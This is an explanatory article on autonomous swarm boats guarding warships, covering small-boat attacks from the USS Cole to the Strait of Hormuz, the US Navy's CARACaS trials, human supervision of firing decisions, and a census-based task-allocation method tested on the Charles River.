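# Autonomous swarm boats for protecting warships, and how they are supervised

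## Small attack boats and the idea of uncrewed guard boats

Autonomous swarm boats are small uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) that work as a swarm, meaning that they coordinate among themselves instead of each having its own operator. A USV is any boat or ship without a crew, whether a distant operator steers it, its own software steers it, or the two take turns. Navies are testing swarm boats as guard boats, which are small USVs that protect a larger ship. Naval planners call the protected ship, such as a carrier, transport or supply ship, the high-value unit. In this role, several boats would spread out around the ship, go to meet approaching craft, inspect them, get in their way and, if a commander allows it, shoot at them.

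The Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014), a press release on the US Navy's first swarm boat trials, described software that let boats choose their own routes, escort a ship and surround a threat. It said a sailor supervising the mission would have to initiate any weapons fire. Most published trials since then have used the same arrangement.

### The attack on USS Cole

Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, who headed the Office of Naval Research in 2014, said that the bombing of USS Cole was not the only reason for the swarm boat work but was "front and center in our minds". The Cole, an American guided-missile destroyer, stopped at the port of Aden in Yemen on 12 October 2000 to refuel. According to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Terrorists Attack USS Cole*, the crew began mooring at 9:30 in the morning and refuelling at about 10:30. At about 11:15 a small boat approached, and the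 two men in it made friendly gestures. Shortly afterwards the boat exploded against the ship's port side and tore a hole about 12 metres high and wide. By the Navy's account, 17 sailors died. Official counts of the injured differ slightly. *Navy Honors Killed, Injured in USS Cole Attack* (2010), from the American military's media service DVIDS, gives 39, while Cox (2020), in *Attack on USS Cole (DDG-67)*, gives 37.

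Samuel Cox, the Navy's director of naval history, also explains why the crew had little information to act on. Al-Qaeda had tried to attack the destroyer The Sullivans in the same way and in the same harbour in January 2000, but the attackers overloaded their boat with explosives and it stuck in the mud. Nobody in the United States learned of that attempt until after the attack on the Cole. Another 27 US Navy ships had made short fuel stops at Aden without trouble. Intelligence agencies had warned that attacks could come anywhere in the region at any time, but these warnings gave a crew in Aden no reason to single out one boat.

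Navy investigators then reviewed the 62 protective measures that applied to the ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tragedy Update* (2001), they judged many of the measures the crew had skipped irrelevant to the attack, but concluded that at least 11 might have prevented it or reduced the damage, including identifying small craft as they approached. The Defense Department's *DoD USS Cole Commission Report* described a broader weakness in the protection of forces moving between bases.

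Klunder, who was speaking for the office developing the software, claimed that uncrewed boats could have stopped the attackers long before they got near the ship. Events at Aden only partly support him. A guard boat could have met the attackers farther out, told them to stop and moved into their path. If they had pushed past it, the destroyer's crew would have had a warning that they never got. But the guard boat would still have met two waving men in a working harbour, and somebody would have had to decide whether their boat was a threat.

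### Massed fast boats in the Gulf

In the Persian Gulf, Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a military force separate from the regular navy, operates large fleets of crewed speedboats. Cox notes that by 2000 these boats often came within close visual range of American ships, sometimes provocatively. Duncan Potts, a former British vice admiral, told Reuters in April 2026 that Iran turned increasingly to such methods after the "tanker war" of the 1980s effectively destroyed its conventional navy.

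Potts's remarks appear in Insurance Journal's *Iran Fast-Boat Swarms Add to Hormuz Threats for Shipping* (2026), which followed Iran's seizure of two container ships near the Strait of Hormuz. Maritime security specialists estimated that Iran had hundreds, perhaps thousands, of small fast boats before its war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, many in coastal tunnels or among civilian vessels. The boats carry heavy machine guns and rocket launchers, and some carry anti-ship missiles. Daniel Mueller of the security company Ambrey said that a seizure typically involves about a dozen boats, and that Iran had used them this way at least seven times since 2019. However, an Iranian shipping source said that crews cannot shoot from small boats in rough seas, and summer winds make the sea off Iran rough.

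The boats have done much worse against warships. On 4 May 2026 Iran sent small craft, missiles and drones against two American destroyers in the strait. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, said that half a dozen of the boats were destroyed (The Maritime Executive, *Iran Attacked Two US Navy Destroyers During First Day of Project Freedom*, 2026). CENTCOM (2026) reported another attack on three destroyers on 7 May, with missiles, drones and small boats, and said that nothing hit them. These accounts come from only one side of the fighting, but they are consistent with the view of Jeremy Binnie, an analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes. He told Reuters that fast boats attacking a warship would probably suffer very heavy casualties even if they came from several directions at once.

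Binnie also expected the boats to be harder to eliminate than Iran's larger ships, and in July American forces were still attacking them. Naval Today's *US forces strike more than 60 Iran’s small attack boats* (2026) reports that the targets of a single wave of strikes included more than 60 Revolutionary Guard boats. Ships with few guns and no helicopter are the most exposed to such a fleet. They include many transports and supply ships, which are among the high-value units that guard boats would escort.

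### Explosive boats without crews

The attackers of the Cole died with their boat. A one-way attack boat makes the same kind of attack with nobody aboard. It is a USV that serves as the weapon and is destroyed when it hits its target. The Houthis, an Iran-aligned armed movement in Yemen, used one in 2017 against the Saudi frigate Al-Madinah and killed two of its crew, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026). According to the same article, Ukraine then developed the idea with purpose-built hulls, control from beyond the horizon and massed attacks meant to overwhelm a ship's defences.

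The best-known Ukrainian design is the Magura V5. It is 5.5 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, with a cruising speed of 40.7 kilometres an hour (about 22 knots) and a top speed of 77.8 (about 42 knots), according to figures the news service Nordot takes from a Ukrainian state trading company. The Kyiv Post reports that it carries up to 320 kilograms of explosives and attacks by ramming. In early February 2024, a group of Maguras, reportedly six, cornered and sank the missile corvette Ivanovets. Ukraine's military says Maguras also sank the landing ship Caesar Kunikov later that month.

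On the night of 4 March 2024, Ukrainian uncrewed boats hit the patrol ship Sergei Kotov near the Kerch Strait. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 5, 2024* (Institute for the Study of War, 2024) summarises a statement by Ukrainian military intelligence, which claimed severe damage to both sides of the hull, seven sailors dead and six wounded. Damage on both sides suggests that the boats came from more than one direction, which splits a ship's gunfire. News organisations could not verify the strike at the time. The US newspaper Sun Journal noted that Russia's defence ministry had not commented, though some Russian military bloggers confirmed the loss of the ship.

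It is debatable how far these boats alone decided the outcome. *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine’s Success in the Black Sea*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that Ukraine could not have held off the Russian fleet without uncrewed vessels. Yet the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *A sinking fleet* attributes the first major Russian losses, the landing ship Saratov and the cruiser Moskva in the spring of 2022, to missiles, so the boats joined a campaign that was already under way.

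Marine Link (2024) reported in July that Houthi explosive boats had attacked at least three merchant ships within a few weeks and had helped to sink the cargo ship Tutor, which a missile also hit. The boat that struck the Tutor carried mannequins in place of a crew, as Fenix Insight's *Houthi Skiff-type one-way attack uncrewed surface vessel* (2025) describes.

A year later, in July 2025, the Houthis attacked the Eternity C with a mixture of methods, but accounts differ. A military reporting service for merchant ships reported rocket-propelled grenades fired from a small craft, while the Houthis claimed to have used naval drones and six missiles. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen Houthis Attacks on Cargo Ships Apparent War Crimes* (2025) gives both versions. The Washington Institute's *Lethal Attacks Show Strengthened Houthi Control over Red Sea Transit* describes at least eight small craft. Two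 explosive boats reportedly hit the ship while armed men in other boats fired at the bridge. If so, the defenders faced crewed and uncrewed boats at the same time.

### How a ship defends itself, and how long it has

A crew has to find a small boat and then work out what it is. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) reviews the ways to do this. Radar gives a boat's position, course and speed but not its type. The automatic identification system, a radio transponder that broadcasts a vessel's name and position, is compulsory for larger ships but optional for small craft, so a missing signal does not establish what a boat is. Cameras with recognition software can assign a type, but only from the boat's appearance. Human lookouts also judge by appearance, and they tire. In one simulated closed-circuit television watch cited in the paper, two-thirds of the operators missed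 a conspicuous event within their field of attention, and experienced staff did no better than novices. A ship's lookouts have a different job from people watching screens, but the result is a reason not to rely on a single lookout.

The crew then warns the boat off by radio, loudspeaker, horn or lights, and may also fire flares or warning shots. If the boat keeps coming, the crew can shoot with machine guns, light cannon and, on larger warships, the main gun. A helicopter lets the crew act much farther from the ship. Tell's *US Warships Destroy Iranian Boats in Strait of Hormuz Showdown* (2026), citing statements attributed to American defence sources, reports that attack helicopters helped repel Iranian fast boats in May 2026. However, helicopters are few, and Binnie warned that shoulder-fired missiles would threaten low-flying aircraft.

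All of this has to happen within a few minutes. One knot is one nautical mile (1,852 metres) an hour, so a boat at 40 knots covers 40 × 1,852 ÷ 3,600, or about 20.6 metres every second. It would reach a stationary ship in about 7.5 minutes from 5 nautical miles away, and in 90 seconds from 1 nautical mile. The table repeats this calculation for published boat speeds, with times rounded to the nearest five seconds.

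| Speed | Boat | From 5 nautical miles | From 1 nautical mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 knots | Magura V5, cruising | 13 min 40 s | 2 min 45 s |
| 40 knots | Reference case | 7 min 30 s | 1 min 30 s |
| 42 knots | Magura V5, top speed | 7 min 10 s | 1 min 25 s |
| 45 knots | Converted Houthi patrol boat | 6 min 40 s | 1 min 20 s |
| 52 knots | Fastest reported Houthi Toufan boat | 5 min 45 s | 1 min 10 s |

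The Houthi speeds come from Reifschneider, who adds that the patrol boat carried a 454-kilogram warhead. A ship under way can gain time by steaming away from an attacking boat, but a ship alongside a fuel pier cannot. If the ship steams directly away at 20 knots, a 40-knot boat gains on it at only 20 knots and needs 15 minutes to close the same 5 miles.

The times are also upper limits, because they assume that somebody recognises the threat as soon as the boat starts its run. An attacker can move slowly like ordinary traffic and turn in late, which in Reifschneider's simulations could cut the warning to about a minute. If the defender hesitates for thirty seconds, the boat gets about 620 metres closer.

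### What guard boats add

A guard boat moves the first close encounter away from the ship. If a 40-knot attack boat begins its run 5 nautical miles out and a 30-knot guard boat leaves the ship's side at once, the two meet after a little over four minutes, 2.1 miles from the ship, with the attacker about 3 minutes 15 seconds from its target. A guard boat already on station 2 miles out on the attacker's side would meet it 3.3 miles from the ship, with nearly five minutes left, but one 2 miles out on the opposite side would meet it only 1 mile from the ship, with 90 seconds left.

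The last case is the reason to use several guard boats. Nobody knows beforehand which side an attack will come from, and Iranian and Ukrainian crews have both practised attacking from several sides. A ring of guard boats probably has at least one boat on the right bearing and others behind it, whereas a single boat could be in the wrong place. The boats behind matter because a 30-knot guard boat cannot catch a 40-knot attacker that has gone past. It gets one pass in which to look, warn, block or shoot, and then another boat or the ship's own guns have to take over.

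Distance also helps a crew judge whether an approaching boat is hostile, which the crew of the Cole could not do. If a guard boat blocks a fisherman's path and tells him by loudspeaker to turn away, he will usually turn away. A skipper who swerves around it and speeds up gives the ship's crew evidence of hostile intent that radar could not provide, while they still have time to act.

Inspecting a suspicious boat is also dangerous. Someone or something has to go close to a skiff to see whether the figures in it are people or mannequins, and the skiff may be full of explosives. In 2014 Robert Brizzolara, who managed the swarm boat programme at the Office of Naval Research, gave this danger as his main argument for uncrewed boats, since nobody would be at risk if an adversary fired on one. That is true of the navy's own people, but an uncrewed boat doesn't make the inspection safer for the people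 in the other boat, who may be fishermen and whom the inspector now sees through a camera.

The same press release also claimed that several USVs together cost a fraction of what one large crewed ship costs. That is true but irrelevant to guard duty, because a navy must pay for the boats in addition to the ship they protect. The release does not compare the cost of USVs with that of crewed patrol boats or helicopters, which would be fairer.

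Evidence that one uncrewed boat can stop another in combat is very recent. In September 2026, *Ukraine Claims First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) reported Ukraine's claim that one of its boats had destroyed another drone boat with a machine gun. This is one side's claim about one engagement, but it describes what a guard boat would have to do.

### Five functions, and where the person stands

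A group of guard boats has five tasks, and software may or may not handle each one, so it is more useful to ask which tasks are automated than whether a boat as a whole is autonomous.

- Steering: following a route at a given speed without hitting anything.
- Keeping formation: holding a position relative to the ship and the other boats as all of them move.
- Choosing which boat responds: sending one or more boats to a new contact and closing the gap that they leave behind.
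- Identifying a contact: deciding whether an approaching craft is a fishing boat, a yacht, a patrol boat or an attacker.
- Firing: using a weapon against a particular craft at a particular moment.

A mistake in steering may cause a collision, and a mistake in choosing may leave one side of the ship unguarded for a few minutes. A mistake in identification is harmless by itself but becomes lethal if a person or program fires because of it.

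The two common terms for human supervision, "in the loop" and "on the loop", make sense only when applied to one function at a time. A human is in the loop for a function if the system cannot carry it out until a person approves. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a guard boat might steer itself around a buoy while a supervisor on the ship watches its track on a screen and can stop it, but be unable to fire its machine gun until the supervisor approves. The supervisor is then on the loop for steering and in the loop for firing. Describing the whole boat as "human in the loop" hides most of what its software does, while "autonomous" wrongly suggests that it can fire without approval.

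Requiring a supervisor's approval to fire can also give less human control than it appears to. If software has already labelled a contact hostile and the supervisor has a minute to agree or disagree, the supervisor formally makes the decision but relies on the software's identification. A supervisor on the loop, who can stop the system but does not approve each action, may notice a problem too late when watching ten boats. Both arrangements need a working radio link. If jamming cuts it, a function that needs approval stops, but one that is only supervised continues and nobody can halt it.

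Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* (2026) reports that on or about 28 September the warship Cooperstown launched four aerial drones and one uncrewed boat against the former USS Simpson, a retired American frigate. They made three strikes, as part of a wider set of live-fire attacks that together sank the hull. A Navy spokesperson said that the exercise was commanded primarily from an operations centre ashore, where a robotics coordinator monitored the status of each system. The article does not describe the five vehicles coordinating among themselves, choosing a target, or firing without a person's approval. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) cited this article but went beyond it, making the widely repeated claim that the Simpson was the first ship to be sunk by "an autonomous swarm".

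Some accounts also give the wrong year. Defense One calls the exercise UNITAS 2026, but its article appeared in May 2026 and places the sinking in the previous autumn. A Navy photograph caption, DVIDS's *UNITAS 2025 Robotics and Autonomous Systems Hub aboard USS Cooperstown (LCS 23)* (2025), dates a drone flight above the Cooperstown to 22 September 2025, during UNITAS 2025. The Simpson therefore sank in 2025, with one uncrewed boat among the attackers.

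## The US Navy's swarm boat trials of 2014 and 2016

In August 2014, the US Navy's Office of Naval Research held a two-week trial on the James River in Virginia, using a group of uncrewed boats to guard a ship. It announced the trial that October. In a second trial in 2016, four boats patrolled part of the Chesapeake Bay. Both trials used a control kit called CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing).

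### The escort on the James River

In the 2014 trial, the researchers' own vessel, the Relentless, played the part of a high-value ship under escort. *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment* (Tucker, 2014) describes it moving down the river with small boats around it when a helicopter crew noticed another boat coming suspiciously close. Once alerted, the escorts found the intruder with radar and infrared sensors and moved to encircle it. They had to get close enough to engage it while staying near enough to one another to block its path to the ship. They sounded warnings over loudspeakers and flashed their lights while the Relentless moved away.

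In this account the helicopter crew, not the software, judged the boat suspicious. The software then steered the swarm boats, kept them spaced and closed the ring, which is difficult with several fast boats on a river.

Between them, the boats carried a .50-calibre machine gun and three kinds of non-lethal payload: loudspeakers, flashing lights and a microwave device that Tucker calls a heat ray. A supervisor can therefore warn another boat, then threaten it, before shooting. Defense One's *Navy puts autonomous 'swarmboats' into action* (2014) reports that Rear Admiral Klunder, the head of the Office of Naval Research, told reporters that boats under remote control could also have fired on the intruder. None of the accounts describes any shooting.

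### How many boats ran without an operator

The Office of Naval Research said that as many as 13 boats operated "using either autonomous or remote control", without saying how many used each. The journalist Tucker wrote that all 13 had an unprecedented degree of autonomy, while Popular Science's *Navy Demonstrates Swarm Of Armed Robot Boats* (2014) called them remotely controlled.

The test probably used five autonomous boats. Robert Brizzolara, who managed the programme, said that the new thing about it was "having five USVs" working "together with no humans on board". The quotation comes from a blog's copy of a press report, *US Navy Autonomous Swarm Boats* (2014), which would be weak evidence by itself, but better sources also give the number as five. Baker, writing for the trade site Naval Technology, counts five USVs working together within a fleet of up to 13. A photograph caption in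 Defense One describes the other eight boats as "high-speed maneuvering surface targets", which lead the way while the five USVs escort the Relentless.

These targets are fast inflatable boats that the Navy normally uses to play attackers in exercises. A Navy caption reproduced by NDU Press describes four of them, on 13 August, as "remotely operated". Another, at Federal News Network, describes eight of them a day later only as "unmanned". NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which developed CARACaS, later worked on automating the same type of boat. According to JPL's *Fast Formation Control for Multiple Autonomous Seaborne Test Vehicles*, the Navy's target boats ran mainly by remote control, with one operator for each.

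Some evidence conflicts with this account. Baker writes that crewed vessels also took part, which is hard to reconcile with captions describing 13 boats without crews. Two years later, Defense Daily reported that each of the 13 had decided on its own whether to escort the ship or encircle the intruder. That report may have simplified what Brizzolara told reporters, or more boats may have run autonomously on some days than on others.

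The number matters because Klunder said that a manoeuvre which used to take 40 people now took one. A small patrol craft normally has a crew of three or four, so 13 of them would need at least 39 sailors, which is presumably where the 40 comes from. But if eight of the boats each had a remote driver, the escort needed at least nine people, counting one supervisor for the other five. According to both captions, the target boats moved to blocking positions, so human drivers may have done much of the blocking.

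### What the CARACaS kit does

At his briefing, Klunder held up the core of the kit, a cube of stacked circuit boards about the size of a paperweight. It takes in data from an ordinary 360-degree radar and from visible-light and infrared cameras. The software uses these data to build a picture of nearby vessels and obstacles. The boats share what they detect over a low-bandwidth link, so each has roughly the same picture, including things that only another boat's sensors can detect. The software on each boat then plans the boat's route and speed and selects its next action.

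Brizzolara described this as replicating the work of a human boat pilot and then adding "team behaviors" for several boats at once. JPL's *Autonomy and Situational Awareness for UMS* mentions another requirement, that the boats follow the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. Any escort would need to do this, since most of the vessels it meets are ordinary traffic.

Only part of the system came from NASA's Mars rovers, though Tucker writes that NASA designed it for them. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, traced the history in a 2019 report published with The Atlantic. A radio command from Earth would arrive ten minutes too late to stop a rover tumbling over a rock, so the rovers needed sensors and computers that could avoid obstacles without help. Navy engineers asked a team that had worked on the rovers' sensors to do the same for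 boats at sea, where the surface and everything on it moves. By 2009 the team had put six cameras in a weatherproof case around a mast and linked them to software that compared the images with a library of ships and sea scenes. The algorithms that let several boats work together came later.

Officials stressed that the kit was cheap. Defense One gives the price as several thousand dollars a boat, and Task & Purpose's *Automated Swarm Boats Are Next Up In Drone Warfare* puts it as low as $2,000. The Navy could install the kit in boats it already owned, including those aboard destroyers and carriers. These prices cover only the conversion of each boat, not weapons or the people who supervise the boats. Tucker reports that the programme's largest cost was developing the algorithms.

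### The supervisor, the kill switch and the decision to fire

A sailor supervising one of the boats would see a map of the situation overlaid with the radar picture, and would need to step in only if the boat did not respond as expected. It is less clear how many boats one sailor could supervise. Klunder compared one sailor monitoring a patrol craft with the three or four who would normally crew it, but he also said that a single operator could control a unit of 20 or 30. Watching 30 boats is a very different job from watching one, and the accounts of the trial do not mention any test of how many a person can follow before missing something.

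Brizzolara told reporters that CARACaS had two backup systems, each with an independent kill switch that could shut a boat down. Klunder spoke of three failsafes, probably counting the main system along with the two backups. One of these protections automatically stops a boat that loses contact. That is a sensible precaution on a river in Virginia, where the worst outcome of a lost signal is a runaway boat. In an actual escort, however, the ship would sail on and leave the stopped boat behind, so an enemy able to jam the link could remove the whole guard.

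The press release required a supervising sailor to initiate any fire. Klunder went further in remarks that Motherboard quotes, promising "always a human in the loop" for designating a target as well as for destroying it. If the Navy keeps to that rule, a sailor also has to judge whether an approaching boat is a target.

Tucker quotes critics who were worried by the general trend. Matthew Bolton, a political scientist at Pace University, argued that telling a fighter from a non-combatant takes a soldier's judgement and that no one should hand this task to a machine. Klunder's rule requiring a sailor's approval meets that objection, at least on paper. The computer scientist Steven Omohundro warned that hackers or enemies might take control of autonomous weapons. The rule does not meet this second objection, because an intruder who can send the approval can get around it.

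### The harbour patrol of 2016

In the second trial, which the Navy called Swarm2 or Swarm II, four unarmed boats had a different task, guarding a harbour-sized area of open water in the lower Chesapeake Bay. They had no ship to stay close to, and nobody told them which vessel to go after. *Autonomous Swarmboats* (Smalley, 2016), the official account, dates the trial to October, but Inside Defense gives 6 September to 3 October, so most of it took place in September.

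When an unknown vessel entered the area, the boats' software assigned one of them to approach it. That boat moved in quickly, classified the vessel as harmless or suspicious, and sent the result to the others, which could help track and trail the vessel. The rest kept patrolling. The boats sent status updates to a human supervisor throughout.

Defense Daily recounts an example Brizzolara gave reporters. A boat playing an attacker entered the area, and the group assigned one USV to trail it. A few minutes later a second attacker arrived, and the group assigned another USV to it. Motherboard reports that the remaining two boats held back, so they were still available if a third intruder came.

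*CARACaS Multi-Agent Maritime Autonomy for Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (Wolf, Rahmani and colleagues, 2017) names four behaviours behind this: Patrol, Track, Inspect and Trail. The software carried these out and also used the shared picture to decide which tasks were needed. It updated the list whenever a vessel appeared or left, or a guard boat developed a fault. Nobody had to assign tasks to the boats during the mission, though a supervisor could monitor events and deal with exceptions.

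According to Smalley, the boats could now divide tasks among themselves and had more behaviours and tactics than in 2014, and new software could classify vessels from camera images. Motherboard called the earlier swarm, which could not divide tasks, "kind of dumb" because where one boat went, the others went too. Encircling an intruder with every available boat can work well against one attacker, but it would leave the other side of the ship open to a second.

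JPL's *USV Swarm II Demo, 2016* (2016) describes the result as "eliminating the need for an operator in the loop". That is right for steering and for choosing which boat responds, but it does not extend to firing, since the boats had no guns and no attack behaviour in their software. Identification had changed most since 2014, when a helicopter crew picked out the suspicious boat. In 2016 software labelled the boat "suspicious" and the supervisor learned of it afterwards. That label does not designate a target in Klunder's sense, but on an armed boat it could influence the sailor who decides whether to fire.

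The accuracy of the labels therefore matters, but the official accounts give no error rates for either trial. To assess the classification, a reader would need to know how many vessels the boats inspected, how many harmless ones they called suspicious and how many hostile ones they let pass. It would also help to know how often the supervisor had to intervene. Wolf and colleagues wrote their paper partly to describe how the software performed, but their abstract contains no numbers either.

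According to Motherboard, the researchers had loaded images of the "enemy" vessels into the boats beforehand, which suggests that the test was fairly easy. Matching a boat to a stored picture is still difficult on moving water, with spray and glare on the lens. However, Wolf and colleagues say that the purpose of inspection was to infer a vessel's intent. A stored picture cannot show intent, because an attacker could use an ordinary fishing boat.

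The radio network was also basic. Commander Luis Molina of the Office of Naval Research said the team had deliberately built only what the demonstration needed. A larger group with more missions would need much more bandwidth, and so would depend more heavily on a link that an enemy can attack.

### Would the boats have stopped the attack on the Cole?

Klunder made a stronger claim about the Cole to reporters than he did in the press release. The release quoted him as saying that uncrewed boats "could have stopped" the attack, but at the briefing he said that the systems used on the James River "would have prevented the Cole".

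The 2014 trial on the James River cannot support the claim that swarm boats would have prevented the attack on the USS Cole at Aden. A helicopter crew had already identified the intruder in the trial, but nobody had singled out the attackers' boat at Aden. Even the more advanced software used in 2016 was given pictures of its opponents in advance, and no one had a picture of the attackers' boat.

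The guard boats would also have needed people to launch and watch them. The Cole's crew, which had skipped other protective measures, might not have launched them either.

### "Inside a year"

Klunder also said that the decision was not his office's to make, but that "all indications" were that the Navy would deploy the system within a year. But Lawrence Schuette, the office's acting director of research, told Task & Purpose that the work was at the very beginning of the acquisition process. He expected the Navy to introduce something similar in quantity about ten years later.

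Schuette was much more accurate. In December 2016, more than two years after Klunder's forecast, the Office of Naval Research was planning to develop CARACaS further before scheduling another test. Molina said only that the Navy would "eventually" use such boats widely.

A separate project had got no further by the summer of 2019. NSWCDD's *Navy, Marine Corps Leaders Witness New Expeditionary Warfare USV in Action* (2019), from a Navy weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, describes a 40-foot boat with a machine gun and a missile launcher that protected a high-value asset in a demonstration in North Carolina. The software searched for possible threats, and operators decided whether to engage them. After the demonstration, the Navy and the Marine Corps still had to determine whether any of the technology was worth developing further.

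Klunder may have been thinking of the hardware, which was cheap and took his team nine months to turn into a demonstration. But a demonstration shows that a system can work on a particular day, and a captain relying on it needs to know how often it fails. Brizzolara made much the same point in 2019, while managing the Navy's large uncrewed ship Sea Hunter. He told the Center for Public Integrity that commanding officers would have to trust such systems to do the right thing at the right time, and that he planned to bring them "a body of evidence".

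### From guard boats to target boats

CARACaS remained in use after the forecast, but mostly in other roles. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, set up to speed new technology into service, took an interest after the 2014 trial and redirected the work towards attack. In October 2018 the Marine Corps tested about half a dozen 35-foot inflatable boats off Wallops Island in Virginia, under a programme called Sea Mob. The JPL control system positioned the boats so that machine guns on their bows could, in theory, cover troops landing on a beach. People familiar with the test called it a success, but neither the Marine Corps nor the head of the Office of Naval Research would discuss it.

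CARACaS was first demonstrated as a defence against small-boat attacks, but its best-documented use is helping the Navy to simulate them. The Navy chose it to coordinate fast boats that play swarming attackers in exercises. *Swarms of Pirates* (Vander Hook, Seto and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting system, which the Navy was actively using by 2020. The boats were high-speed targets of the same type that had helped to escort the Relentless.

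This paper explains in detail how the boats coordinate, which the official accounts of the two swarm trials do not. An operator steers a "virtual leader", a boat that exists only as a position and speed in the shared data, and orders a formation around it, such as a line or a wedge. Each real boat broadcasts its position, speed and operating mode three to ten times a second. The boats exchange nothing else, so they cannot negotiate which boat goes where.

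Each boat separately works out which boat should take which place in the formation, which has at least as many places as there are boats. It looks for the assignment with the lowest total score, where the score depends on how long each boat would take to reach its place. Because all the boats start from identical data and use the same method, they reach the same answer, and each goes to its assigned place. If a line of boats has to turn back sharply, for example, the boats can swap places, which is quicker than each swinging round to its old position. Each boat then plans its path seven seconds ahead, in one-second steps, and adjusts the plan to avoid its neighbours. If two boats still come closer than the sum of their safety distances, the software stops them.

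The Navy tested this against a competing system in trials that began in 2017. In the final, held over a week in 2019, four boats changed formation at speeds of up to 35 knots without breaching a safety distance, and JPL's team received the maximum score. Computer simulations had predicted only roughly how long the formation changes would take, accounting for about 60 per cent of the variation across 37 changes. Some of the largest errors came in rougher water. In all of the testing, the only safety violations followed occasional interruptions in the radio signals that give each boat its neighbours' positions.

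The more serious limitation for a guard boat is that these boats can avoid only one another. They cannot detect a vessel that does not carry the Navy's own transmitter, and they often break the rules of the road, which is acceptable only because the test range is closed to other traffic. Human operators choose the maximum speed by looking at the waves. Vander Hook and colleagues consider controlling several boats with high-level commands close to a solved problem. They think the main work left is in sensing, operating in rough seas and sharing the water with crewed vessels. A guard boat would face all three problems as soon as it entered service.

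The trials also showed that good performance did not guarantee trust. In one formation change, the mathematically fastest solution sent a boat backwards through the group and into a high-speed hairpin turn. Operators nicknamed this manoeuvre the "Crazy Ivan". When a boat did something unexpected, observers tended to assume that the system had failed. They preferred a slower manoeuvre, in which the boat slowed down until its new place in the formation caught up with it, because a human driver would have done the same.

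## How guard boats divide the work in a river experiment

The Navy reported that the boats in its 2016 trial divided intruders among themselves, but the official accounts do not explain how. Paine, Bizyaeva and Benjamin set out a complete method for the same kind of task in *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* and tested it on the Charles River, beside the sailing pavilion of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Seven small USVs guarded a larger one, 16 feet long. Each boat ran its own copy of the software on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. No central computer assigned the tasks, and a station on shore only monitored the boats.

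Each guard boat could patrol the area around the protected vessel, loiter close to it at low speed to save battery, or intercept an intruder. To intercept, a boat used a behaviour called Trail, and the paper describes no attempt to block an intruder or fire at it.

The method has two layers. In the upper layer, the group divides itself among the three tasks, and in the lower layer, each boat turns its task into a heading and a speed.

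### What each boat receives from the others

Each guard boat has its own position, from satellite navigation, and its own battery level. Once a second, it receives a short message from each neighbour containing that boat's "opinions", numbers for how strongly it favours each option. The messages were 22 to 25 bytes long, though the essential content would have fitted into four bytes.

The software on every boat applies the same rule, so a neighbour's leaning towards patrol is a hint that its battery is fairly full. The boats do not send each other their battery levels. This keeps the messages small and means the boats don't have to agree on a shared picture of the situation before they choose.

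Patrolling boats also need one another's positions to divide up the water, and every guard boat needs the position of each intruder, which the protected vessel broadcasts. Paine and colleagues assume that all the guard boats receive this broadcast. The choice of who responds is therefore spread across the group, but the list of targets comes from a single vessel. The boats' radios also connected to a router at the shore station, so the radio network may have been centralised.

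### How the group splits between tasks

The "census" in the paper's title is a weighted count of the neighbours' opinions. With only two options, such as patrolling and loitering, each boat needs one number. If it is positive the boat patrols, and if it is negative the boat loiters. The number changes over time according to this equation:

dzᵢ/dt = −dᵢzᵢ + uᵢ S(αᵢzᵢ + Σₖ γᵢₖzₖ) + bᵢ

- zᵢ is the opinion of boat i, and zₖ is the opinion of a neighbour, boat k. The sum Σₖ runs over all the neighbours.
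- dᵢ is the boat's resistance to forming a strong opinion. It pulls zᵢ back towards zero, which means undecided.
- αᵢ sets how far the boat's present opinion reinforces itself.
- γᵢₖ sets how much, and in which direction, boat k influences boat i.
- S is a function that levels off, so that the neighbours' influence cannot grow without limit.
- uᵢ is the boat's "attention", the weight it gives to everything inside S.
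- bᵢ is the boat's own reason for preferring one option, such as a full battery.

The sign of γᵢₖ determines whether the boats all choose the same task or split between patrolling and loitering. If it is positive, a neighbour that leans towards patrol makes boat i lean that way too, and the whole group ends up on one task. Guard duty needs some boats on each task, so it needs a negative γᵢₖ, which makes boat i lean towards loitering when a neighbour leans towards patrol.

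Attention determines whether the boats choose at all. If it is low, resistance brings their opinions back to zero. Above a critical value, the undecided state becomes unstable and the group falls into one of several stable splits. The researchers kept attention above that value in all their experiments so that the boats could not get stuck undecided.

The influences and the boats' own inputs together determine what share of the boats takes on each task, without anyone setting a quota. This is easiest to see in another of the paper's experiments, a game of capture the flag with three boats a side. The researchers used the average input across the team to control how many boats defended, and the differences between the boats' inputs to control which ones did.

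In the guard mission, battery level separates the patrolling boats from the loitering ones. If κᵢ is the fraction of its battery that boat i has used, c is the extra battery cost of patrolling and η is a constant chosen by the designers, then the boat's input is −ηcκᵢ for patrolling and +ηcκᵢ for loitering. A drained boat therefore leans towards loitering and a fresh one towards patrol. The aim is to minimise the spread in battery use across the group:

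V = Σᵢ (κᵢ − κ̄)²

Here κ̄ is the group's average battery use. Keeping well-charged boats on patrol also helps because a patrolling boat is likely to be closest to an intruder and would need energy to chase it.

When an intruder appears, interception becomes a third option. Each boat now keeps one opinion for each option, adjusted so that the three add up to zero, and takes the task with the highest. Its input for interception depends on Jᵢ, its straight-line distance to the nearest intruder in metres:

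- If Jᵢ is less than 25, the input is 1.
- If Jᵢ is between 25 and 100, the input is (100 − Jᵢ) ÷ 75.
- If Jᵢ is more than 100, the input is 0.

A boat 40 metres away thus has an input of 0.8, and one 85 metres away has an input of 0.2.

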